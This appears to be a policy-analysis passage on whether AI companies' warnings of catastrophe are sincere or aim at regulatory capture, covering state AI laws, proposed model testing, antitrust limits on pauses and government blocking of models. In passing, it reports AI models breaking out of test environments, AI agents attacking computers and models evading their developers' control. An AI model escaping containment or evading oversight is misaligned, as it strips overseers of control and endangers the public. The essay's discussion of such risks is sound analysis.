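Grace sees little reason to think her respondents' forecasts are highly reliable, and values them mainly as a correction to the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. The polls support Alexander's more modest claim that the fear did not originate in corporate communications departments, but not his statement that outsiders are "just as concerned", since a median of 5% is well below the figures that Hubinger and Kokotajlo give. More recent opinion may be closer to theirs. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

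### The share sale and the charge of hype

The timing of the warnings has added to suspicion that they are advertising. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 both companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares, all within a fortnight. Two days after Coxon resigned, Stauffer (2026) raised the question of motive on a conservative blog in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*. Amodei published his first essay on pacing the frontier about two months before Anthropic's initial public offering on November 19. The offering raised about $81 billion, and the Associated Press called it the biggest ever.

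The sale shows that the warnings did not frighten investors away, but not that they attracted them, since investors also had Anthropic's products and revenue to consider. The timing has another explanation too, because the companies had disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of test environments. Coxon, who set off the September alarm, was accusing Anthropic of recklessness, not promoting its shares.

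The content of the warnings also matters. An executive who wanted to advertise through fear would emphasise how powerful the models are and promise that his company can control them. Some of what Amodei wrote fits this pattern. He described an AI that helps to build its successor, which is an impressive product, and presented Anthropic as willing to admit inspectors. But he also asked for slower progress, which would delay new products. Hubinger told tens of millions of readers that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling a superintelligence. That message would probably not help sell an AI system to a bank that is deciding whether to give it access to its accounts.

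Coxon reported that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press "to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. If he is right, they are doing the opposite of what the hype theory predicts. He is only one witness, and he disagreed with his employer's strategy when he left, but he had no reason to make the executives look more honest than they are.

The accusation is more persuasive about Anthropic's reputation for safety than about the danger itself. The day before the share sale, the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement that Amodei signed in 2023, joined a public protest against the company. Its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), contrasts Anthropic's "safety" branding with what it calls a reckless attempt to build AI that improves itself. These critics believe the warning, but they object that Anthropic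 uses it to appear responsible while racing to build the technology it warns about.

### What a cynical company would say

Companies with dangerous products have usually played down the danger. In January 1954, American tobacco companies bought space in hundreds of newspapers to tell smokers that there was "no proof" that cigarettes caused lung cancer. When reactors at Fukushima melted down in 2011, the president of Tokyo Electric Power, which owned the plant, told staff not to use the word "meltdown". The company admitted this five years later. A cynical AI executive following this pattern would say that the technology is safe and that fears about it come from science fiction.

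Several executives who profit from AI have dismissed fears about it. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that there was no more reason to fear AI than a microwave oven. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every AI developer, so Huang would have had as much reason as anyone to spread fear if it helped sell AI.

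The comparison with tobacco has a weakness, however, because smokers who believe the warning can protect themselves by quitting. A law firm that cancels its AI subscription is no safer from a catastrophe that would harm everyone. A warning of extinction therefore drives away fewer customers from an AI company than a warning of cancer does from a cigarette maker. Arms manufacturers are a better comparison for the hype theory, since their customers want a product that is dangerous to other people. But those customers also need to control the weapon, so an arms maker would lose orders if it announced that its missiles might choose their own targets.

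Warnings can help AI companies impress some investors, recruit staff and get a hearing from legislators, but they can also bring lawsuits, restrictions and nervous customers. Alexander's claim that the plot would be "incredibly dumb" is too strong, but critics who think it would obviously benefit a company have to explain why so few other technology companies have tried it.

### Why motive matters to testimony but not to truth

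The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false by where it came from. Suppose a firm that removes asbestos tells a homeowner that her ceiling contains it. She commits the fallacy if she concludes that the ceiling is clean because the firm would profit from the work. The firm's motive doesn't affect what is in the ceiling, which a laboratory can test.

The homeowner would still be sensible to want the laboratory test. Without it she has only the firm's word, and how far she can trust that depends on how often the firm would say the same thing about a clean ceiling. Likewise, when Amodei describes an incident in which AI agents attacked computers, outsiders can investigate it, so his motives hardly matter. But he has also put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation at 10% to 25%. Outsiders can't check that number directly,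 so anyone who adopts it on his authority has to consider his incentives.

A likelihood ratio measures how much a warning should change someone's mind. It is the probability that the speaker would give the warning if the danger were real, divided by the probability that they would give it if the danger were not real. Suppose an AI company would issue a warning with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it isn't, because warnings benefit the company either way. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. An independent expert might warn with probability 0.7 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it isn't, for a ratio of 3.5. The expert is less likely than the company to warn of a real danger, but the expert's warning is stronger evidence because the expert is much less likely to raise a false alarm.

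A listener converts her starting belief into odds and multiplies them by the ratio. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. After the company's warning, the odds are 1.5 to 9, or about 14%. The table applies the same calculation to the expert and to two other kinds of company. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the warning, from 10% |
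|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that gains somewhat from warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Independent expert | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 28% |
| Company that warns whatever the facts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 10% |
| Company that loses by warning | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 40% |

If a critic proves that a company would issue warnings whatever the facts, then its warnings are not evidence either way, and the listener should stay at 10% rather than go lower. The last row shows why the tobacco comparison matters. If warnings mostly hurt AI companies, as an admission about cancer would have hurt a cigarette maker in 1954, then an executive's warning is better evidence than an independent expert's.

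Silence can also be evidence, and when a company profits from raising the alarm, its silence is stronger evidence than its warning. The company in the first row stays quiet with probability 0.1 if the danger is real and 0.4 if it isn't, a ratio of 0.25. A listener who thought the danger had a 10% chance of being real should lower that to about 3% after hearing no warning.

If the company and the expert reach their views separately, the listener can multiply their ratios to get 5.25, which raises her belief from 10% to about 37%. If ten employees of the company repeated the warning and she counted each as a separate witness with a ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio would be about 58 and her belief would rise from 10% to 87%. That would be a mistake, because the ten have seen the same evidence, heard the same arguments and perhaps joined for the same reason. Hinton and Bengio also know each other's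 work well, so their two warnings should count for somewhat less than two independent ones.

### A sincere warning can still serve the company

On this evidence, Amodei and many of his employees probably mean what they say. Altman's record is more ambiguous. But even sincere warnings can lead to capture, hype or distraction that nobody intended, just as Yandle's bootlegger would profit equally from a ban on Sunday alcohol sales if he supported it for religious reasons.

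Intent still matters when a company asks for trust. If its leaders fear a catastrophe, they are more likely to keep a promise that hurts the company and that nobody enforces, and officials may reasonably give them more freedom than they would give a cynic. Yet people who sincerely fear a danger can favor a remedy that serves their own interests without noticing. Amodei believed that AI could destroy humanity long before he had a company. To justify Anthropic's work, he also has to believe that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than without it. This second belief is much more convenient for him, and neither the 2013 transcript nor any survey of researchers is much evidence for it.

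## Whether the rules that companies ask for shut out rivals

On May 16, 2023, two weeks before he signed the extinction statement, Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new federal agency should license any AI project above a certain level of capability, including those of companies like his own. The agency would revoke the licences of developers who broke its safety standards. One standard might test whether a model could copy itself onto other machines. Outside auditors would check that companies complied. Stigler thought most industries wanted control over who could enter them, and licensing is the most direct form of that control.

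Altman also told the senators that new laws shouldn't hold back smaller companies, open-source projects or small-scale researchers, but he didn't say what level of capability would bring a developer under the rules. A start-up can't plan for a threshold that an agency will set later, and it might cross that threshold just as its models become good enough to take customers from OpenAI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman and also wanted an agency, warned that heavy requirements could keep small firms out without improving safety.

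Congress never created the agency, and OpenAI stopped asking for it. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules on the most capable models in June 2026, the same week Altman met congressional leaders.

A leading company once sought a rule that could have shut out rivals, but it did not get one. Its later reversal is also hard to reconcile with a long-term plan to win licensing. However, the reversal is only weak evidence of good faith, because by 2025 the White House opposed new regulation, and a company that told whoever was in power what they wanted to hear would have made the same change.

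### Who the state laws cover

Three states have passed laws based on warnings of AI catastrophe, and none of these laws requires a licence. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 mainly require large developers to explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risk. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, treats the three laws as versions of one template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds.

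The full duties apply only to a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 69 million hours, to reach the computing threshold. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, that would cost about $140 million, so a ten-person start-up will not reach the threshold by accident.

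Companies above both thresholds must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and issue a report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same figure of 50 people.

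The Illinois law differs from the other two mainly in making large developers pay an independent party to audit their compliance every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other laws. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the Illinois law's fines and starting dates.

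| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing line | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue line for the full duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Yearly outside audit | no | no | from 2028 |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
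| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

These fines would not drive anyone out of the market. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion by August 2026, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). A $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of revenue at that rate, or about seventeen and a half hours of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

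Dario Amodei has written that Anthropic helped to pass all three laws. OpenAI and Meta did not endorse SB 53 before it passed, but both spoke well of it after the governor signed it, and OpenAI also welcomed the New York law. This partly fits the suspicion a former congressional staffer shared with Wei and colleagues, that large companies want their existing practices made law. Anthropic had published its own safety policy in 2023, so SB 53 mostly required what the company already did. But few serious competitors had much catching up to do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral had promised to publish similar policies.

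### How far the exemptions protect challengers

The exemptions protect ordinary start-ups. California's law counts a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power. A start-up that spends $50,000 adapting someone else's open-weight model therefore has no duties under the law, even if the original developer spent hundreds of millions of dollars. These laws do not cover the critics' most common example, the small firm that cannot afford a compliance department.

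Amodei overstated the exemption when he wrote in August 2026 that SB 53 "completely" exempts companies below $500 million in revenue. A developer above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold must still publish a basic report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical incidents, although California's fines apply only to large developers. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows the same division in Illinois, where all frontier developers report incidents but only large ones need a published framework and audits. Few companies fall between the two thresholds, and their duties are light, but they may be the challengers that matter most, such as a new lab with billions from investors, a strong model and hardly any customers.

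The burden is heaviest for companies with revenue just above $500 million, as the compliance-cost example showed, and the Illinois audit could add to it. An auditor's fee probably depends more on the complexity of a developer's systems than on its sales. If the audit cost $2 million a year, that would be 0.4% of revenue for a company at the threshold and 0.003% for Anthropic. This puts the smaller company at a disadvantage, but hardly a decisive one, since it has just spent $140 million or more on a single training run.

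The computing threshold will also cover more companies over time, because it stays fixed while computing gets cheaper. If the price halved every two years, the $140 million training run would cost $35 million after four years. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. If the legislature didn't update the definitions, a law meant for the leading companies would gradually extend to firms well behind them.

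The thresholds treat open and closed models alike, but a developer that crosses them with an open-weight model faces a different problem. It cannot repair or withdraw the model after an incident, because it has lost control of the published weights, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Some strong open models have fallen far below the thresholds. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model that came close to the leading American models in December 2024, used about 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

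A disclosure law puts little extra burden on developers of open-weight models, since they only have to describe the risks honestly. The burden would be much greater if a government could block a release until tests showed that the model was safe. Open-weight developers would then have to answer for every change that anyone might later make to the model, including the removal of its safeguards. Even if the rule were worded identically for everyone, it could keep open models off the market while letting closed ones through. That might still be justified to protect the public, because a dangerous model is more dangerous if nobody can withdraw it.

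### Amodei's proposal to test models and block them

Amodei made such a proposal in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argued that disclosure had been the right policy in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the dangers would take and a detailed law would have created pointless paperwork. He now thought the evidence was clear. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was so good at finding software weaknesses that it threatened banks and critical infrastructure, and Amodei expected biological risks to follow.

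Amodei wanted Congress to regulate AI models much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A qualified outside tester would examine every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the first three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Either a public agency or private organisations inspected by the government could do the testing. Amodei also asked for safeguards against political favouritism. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted that this went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and correctly predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

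Amodei's plan would in effect require a licence, though he does not call it that, because a company could not release a product until officials were satisfied. The plan resembles Altman's from 2023 but is better for challengers in two ways. The threshold depends on computing power, which a company can measure in advance, and the agency could refuse a model on only four grounds.

In July Eric Miller, an adviser on technology and regulation, opposed the plan in *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. He argued that only rich companies could afford the tests, that a ten-person start-up could not cope with complex compliance rules, and that blocking open models would force their users to buy from companies like Anthropic. He compared the plan to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generic ones.

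The computing threshold weakens the first two arguments. Unless Congress set it very low, only companies that can pay for a frontier training run would need the tests, and they could pay for those too. The argument about open models is much stronger, for the reasons already given, and Miller supports it with Amodei's testimony to senators that open-source AI was "going down a very dangerous path". The generic-drug comparison also suits open models better than start-ups, because a free model nearly as good as the best one limits what Anthropic can charge, just as a generic limits the price of a branded drug.

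Miller's third target was export controls on advanced chips, which Anthropic also supports. These controls fit *Raising Rivals' Costs* better than anything in the state laws, because they cost Anthropic almost nothing and make computing scarcer for its Chinese competitors, which publish many of the strongest open-weight models. But the controls also have a national-security case that does not depend on Anthropic, and Washington adopted them in 2022, before Anthropic had released a product. Miller's own objection is that the controls failed because they pushed Beijing to spend billions on its own chip industry.

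David Sacks objected to having any regulator, which in August he called "a DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle departments that Americans associate with long queues. He argued that models would wait for testing and approval while China adopted no such constraint. Delay is a serious problem in an industry where a model can lose its lead within weeks. But Sacks's complaint about queues is partly in tension with his complaint about regulatory capture, because a queue for frontier models would mostly delay the leading companies, including Anthropic, and a firm seeking capture would have little reason to want that.

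Kahn replied to Sacks that San Francisco inspects its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. He conceded that large chains probably find the rules easier to follow, but said the public is better off with food safety laws than without them. This comparison favors Amodei too much, because anyone with modest savings can open a restaurant. Large passenger jets are closer to frontier AI and to Amodei's own model for regulation. Two companies, Boeing and Airbus, make most of them. Certification is one reason newcomers struggle, but the cost of developing a jet would keep most of them out anyway, and few passengers would give up certification to get a third manufacturer.

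Stigler's airline example suggests a more useful distinction, between regulators that control who can compete and regulators that check safety. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes. The Federal Aviation Administration checks whether a plane is safe, without considering whether the market needs another airline. An AI regulator that checked only safety would be less useful to established firms. Whether it kept to that role would depend on the limits Congress wrote into the law.

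### Amodei's answer

Amodei replied to his critics in a post on X in mid-August, after the investor Gavin Baker had attacked him on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. He wrote that Anthropic tries very hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and he cited the $500 million threshold in SB 53. He also said the testing Anthropic recommended to the government was stricter for frontier models than for those behind them. He thought AI tends to concentrate power whatever the rules are, because the best models need the most computing, and that open weights help only somewhat, because running them also takes chips.

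The laws that states have passed support his argument, but it is weaker for a challenger that is catching up. In the same post he welcomed reports that the government would test open-weight models "when they get closer to the frontier". A challenger would be exempt until it began to threaten Anthropic, and would then face the same test as Anthropic. Hviid and Olczak showed that an equal cost can still drive out a competitor, but the cost of testing would probably be too small to do that, compared with the cost of training a frontier model. A test that no open-weight model could pass could shut out those challengers even if it cost little.

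### Would a slowdown be a cartel?

When Amodei called for slower progress in September, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis quickly agreed with him. Critics such as Sacks, who spoke of a cartel, saw this as competitors settling terms. The blogger Trent (2026) wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the word "frontier" in the essay's title "functions like a moat". Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It had just made a profit two quarters in a row and was talking about a potential market of $30 trillion.

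A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit what they sell, or to fix prices, so that all of them earn more. A slowdown would leave existing models on sale but limit the supply of new ones, which could be profitable because a new model usually makes older ones worth less. If every company released a major model once a year instead of every few months, each could charge high prices for longer and spend less on training. Wimbish and Dayen suspected a truce of this kind.

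American law takes the danger seriously. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, an approach called the rule of reason. They condemn a few kinds outright, without hearing any justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, compares several ways to arrange a pause:

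- If each company decides alone to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. The pause would also achieve little, because rivals could carry on.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can order it to stop, the companies have a better defence. But one company's failed test would still hold back the others' products.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with each other, a court could find it illegal without considering whether it made anyone safer.

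The details that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, are also the best proof of an illegal agreement. Even if a court agreed to weigh safety, it might not accept it as an excuse. In 1978 an association of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering was dangerous. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A company that lost such a case could owe three times the damage it had caused, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials did not. Felstead thinks AI might deserve different treatment because the possible harm is so much greater, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to test that in court.

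Companies have more freedom to cooperate on testing and research. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, tested each other's public models in 2025. A federal law on joint research already requires courts to weigh the benefits of such projects and limits the damages companies can owe, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that Congress could amend the law to allow temporary pauses for specific dangers, provided the pauses were open to review. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also publish new guidance to replace the guidelines they withdrew in December 2024. Neither step would exempt the industry from antitrust law in general.

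The simplest solution is a statute, because companies that stop work when the law orders them to are not conspiring. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some forms of coordination would need government support. His November sequel listed five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI systems from building their successors with no human in control. Putting the limits in law makes his proposal less like a cartel in the legal sense, but it does not answer the economic suspicion, because the companies could ask for a statute that suits them.

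Whether a slowdown helps the leading companies depends on who has to slow down. Suppose the leader's best model has 100 points of capability, the challenger's has 70, and each company gains 10 points a month, which puts the challenger three months behind. A limit might halve only the leader's rate of progress until the challenger catches up, or it might halve both companies' rates.

| Rule | Leader after six months | Challenger after six months | Gap |
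|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 160 | 130 | 30 |
| Limit at the frontier only | 130 | 130 | 0 |
| Same limit for both | 130 | 100 | 30 |

The frontier-only limit eliminates the leader's advantage in six months. Applying the same limit to the leader and the challenger keeps the gap in points the same, and the challenger then needs six months instead of three to reach the leader's current level. Real challengers would be a little less predictable, because they learn from the leaders and would slow down somewhat if the leaders did.

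In August Amodei said that he wanted the frontier-only version, and that it "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs and helps challengers". But in the September essay he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He may have meant that no frontier company would lose ground to another. But a slowdown that helps challengers catch up must reduce the leaders' advantage over them. The November essay adds to the difficulty because it combines slower progress with continued limits on chip exports to China. Together these would slow the leaders while making it harder for their Chinese followers to use the time to catch up.

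Musk's support is easier to explain because his AI business was behind Anthropic's, and a limit on the leader would give it a chance to catch up. Altman had less to gain from a rule that would restrict OpenAI almost as much as Anthropic, unless he was worried about losing the race or about how much it cost. None of this shows what either man intended, but a cartel normally protects its members from challengers, and Musk, a challenger, would have been among the first supporters of this one.

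No binding slowdown has followed. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Because the accord is voluntary, it can't shut anyone out. If industry influence produced it, the capture would take the form of weak rules.

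### When the government blocked Anthropic's models

That summer, the federal government had already used a power to block models, and Anthropic was the target. In April Anthropic had announced what Mythos could do to other people's software. Officials then drafted an executive order under which companies would show frontier models to the government before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that an early draft allowed 90 days for review, and that the signed order allowed 30 after objections from the industry, including Sacks. The order described the scheme as voluntary and stated that it created no licensing requirement.

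On June 12, less than two weeks later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on use by foreigners, but it led Anthropic to withdraw both models from public access altogether until July 1.

OpenAI was next. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers, saying the government had asked it to. Altman called this "bad news". On July 8 the administration cleared the model for general release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no single step amounted to licensing but that all of them together did. After what had happened to Anthropic, a company could hardly treat the government's requests as optional. The government had still not published its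 rules by October, when Adam Conner, who wrote that analysis for the left-leaning think tank, published *The Many Open Questions* (2026) on the legal website Lawfare. He observed that outsiders did not know which models the rules covered, who had seen them, or whether companies could still share models with foreign governments.

The episode supports one premise of the capture argument. Anthropic's warning about its own model led to government action, since the executive order was a response to Mythos. The episode gives much less support to the premise that the company would gain. Anthropic could not sell its best products for 19 days, and its closest rival had to delay a launch. Smaller developers and the makers of open-weight models faced no such restriction. PYMNTS' *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some people in the industry miss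 the regulation of the Biden years, which would be unusual if they had won the rules they wanted.

The episode gives Anthropic's defenders only limited support, though, because the company had not asked for this rule. Amodei wanted a law with outside tests, four permitted grounds for refusal and protection from arbitrary decisions. Officials instead adapted a power that Congress had created for exports, and they may not have acted mainly for safety. The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February over military use of its models, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the real aim was to hurt a company the government disliked. If so, the episode is better evidence about this administration than about how a testing law would affect competition.

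It does show that a power to block models can favour one company over another, even if nobody designed it to. Conner imagines a president who holds back one developer's model and approves a competitor's because his family has invested in the competitor. Large companies would also have better access to the officials who decide. Only a handful of companies were in the room when the White House presented its finished framework in August, a source told Nolan (2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the result a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stricter AI rules than Thierer does, also objected to the secrecy.

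The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, and developers disagree about whether that helps them. Some expect to catch up faster because they face fewer obstacles than the leaders. Others fear that cautious customers, such as banks and hospitals, will prefer a closed model that the government has reviewed to an open one that it hasn't. An exemption designed to spare challengers could then help the companies it doesn't cover win customers. Sales figures could eventually settle the disagreement. As long as the rules stay secret, though, a small developer cannot find out whether it may volunteer for the review.

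## Whether companies use safety talk to get weaker rules

When Sam Altman asked senators for a licensing agency in May 2023, OpenAI had already tried to make the EU's draft AI Act less strict. In September 2022 the company sent European officials a white paper, which *Time* obtained and reported on in June 2023. The draft act set heavy duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and some legislators wanted to put general-purpose models in the same category. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to risky uses. It also described its safeguards against misuse.

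The version the European Parliament approved that June did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. It gave their developers a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material. OpenAI got what it wanted on this point, but Google and Microsoft had wanted much the same. There was also a reasonable case for regulating the job-screening software rather than the model underneath it. The final law of 2024 put extra duties on developers of the most powerful models, so the lobbying did not leave those models unregulated.

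The white paper alone doesn't prove that OpenAI's public calls for regulation were insincere, since a company can change its mind in eight months. Altman's behaviour in May 2023 is stronger evidence. In the week before he signed the extinction statement, he said that OpenAI might have to leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the remark within days. He was asking for strict rules from an agency that did not exist while objecting to rules that a parliament was about to vote on. But OpenAI sought softer terms from the Europeans by telling them that its systems were safe enough, not by raising fears of catastrophe.

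### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, was a harder test for the companies because it would have required them to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", as well as describe their precautions. These harms included mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. For a first violation that caused harm, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training. For a $140 million training run, that is $14 million, fourteen times the largest fine under SB 53, the disclosure law California passed a year later.

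OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that it could drive engineers and start-ups out of California. He also argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security. Kwon took the danger seriously, but his proposal would have moved the decision from a legislature that had a bill to Congress, which had none. Elon Musk, whose company xAI the bill would have covered, said that California should probably pass it.

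The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, contrasts this resistance with the companies' enthusiasm for oversight based on their own expertise. The day after the California legislature passed the bill, a federal institute announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily agreed to let it test their models.

Anthropic took a middle course by asking for amendments, getting several of them, and then telling Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Dario Amodei described his part in a long post in December 2026, which the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 reported in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). He wrote that he had expected a veto unless at least one big AI company was neutral, and that the others hated the bill far more than they hated ordinary legislation. So he sketched several alternative designs, turned one into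 legal language with Anthropic's lawyers, wrote most of the letter proposing the amendments, and called the governor.

Wiener's amendments weakened enforcement by dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. A critic could call this small-scale capture through weak rules. Amodei's defence is that only a milder bill had a chance. Nobody can test that now, because Newsom vetoed the amended bill on September 29, 2024.

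Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that its rules did not depend on whether a model was used in a risky setting. His objections implied broader coverage, which the companies had not asked for. The companies may still have influenced him, but so may the academics and the Democrats in Congress who had also urged a veto. After the veto, California had no law on catastrophic AI risk for another year.

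### Safety research as a reason to wait

For a company that wants weak rules, saying that its researchers are dealing with the danger is more useful than warning that nobody has it under control. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how such reassurance could help to weaken rules. It builds on a 2003 argument by the legal scholar Tim Wu that the developers of file-sharing networks had designed their software to get around copyright law. Wu distinguished avoiding a law from changing it, and treated lobbying as the main way to change one. Yew and Judge add that technical work can also help to change the law.

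Their clearest example of avoidance comes from Google. In federated learning, a model trains on data that stays on users' phones and computers. This is good for privacy, but it also means the company never holds the full dataset. In 2021 Google told the European Commission that developers using such techniques could not show that they complied with the AI Act's dataset requirements, or give regulators direct access to the data. Google wanted the law to favour the techniques over the requirements.

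The argument about changing the law concerns evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous. In their voluntary safety policies, AI companies promise to add protections if a model reaches a certain level on these tests, which they describe as rigorous. But when legislators propose binding rules, the companies describe the same science as immature, as OpenAI did in 2023. In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic called the immaturity of the field "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then becomes the obvious next step. Companies pay for some of it, which makes the voluntary system look more scientific and a law look less urgent.

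A test may be good enough for a company to conclude from it that its model needs better security, but still too crude to write into a statute. The argument that tests are too crude for law becomes suspicious if a company keeps making it as the science improves. By June 2026 Amodei had stopped making it and said that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient".

The closest match between a company's request and the final law concerns open-weight models. Google asked the European Union to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, and the final Act exempts much of it. But volunteers and university researchers also wanted the exemption, and it would be hard to separate their influence from Google's. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and Oracle, asked for similar exceptions throughout SB 1047.

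Yew and Judge also find officials repeating a company's description of its own product. In its documents, the European Parliament's archive unit writes that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with feedback from another model, "ensures" that the system follows its rules, which no technique can guarantee. But the archivists were describing a tool, and they do not write Europe's AI laws.

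The study makes the mechanism plausible but does not measure it. Yew and Judge chose examples that illustrate their argument, and they did not interview legislators or compare bills that companies had influenced with bills they had not influenced. They also say they are not arguing that the technologies fail to protect people. One of their comparisons applies to bills now before Congress. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which gave the agencies a reason to rate the bonds generously.

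### The draft bill that Anthropic gave to Congress

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI law that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who confirmed the draft and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

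Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already introduced a bill on the subject, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on July 23. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records it as pending. The two texts are similar enough to compare clause by clause.

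| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | More than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | The same |
| Causes that count | A biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control | Also chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight |
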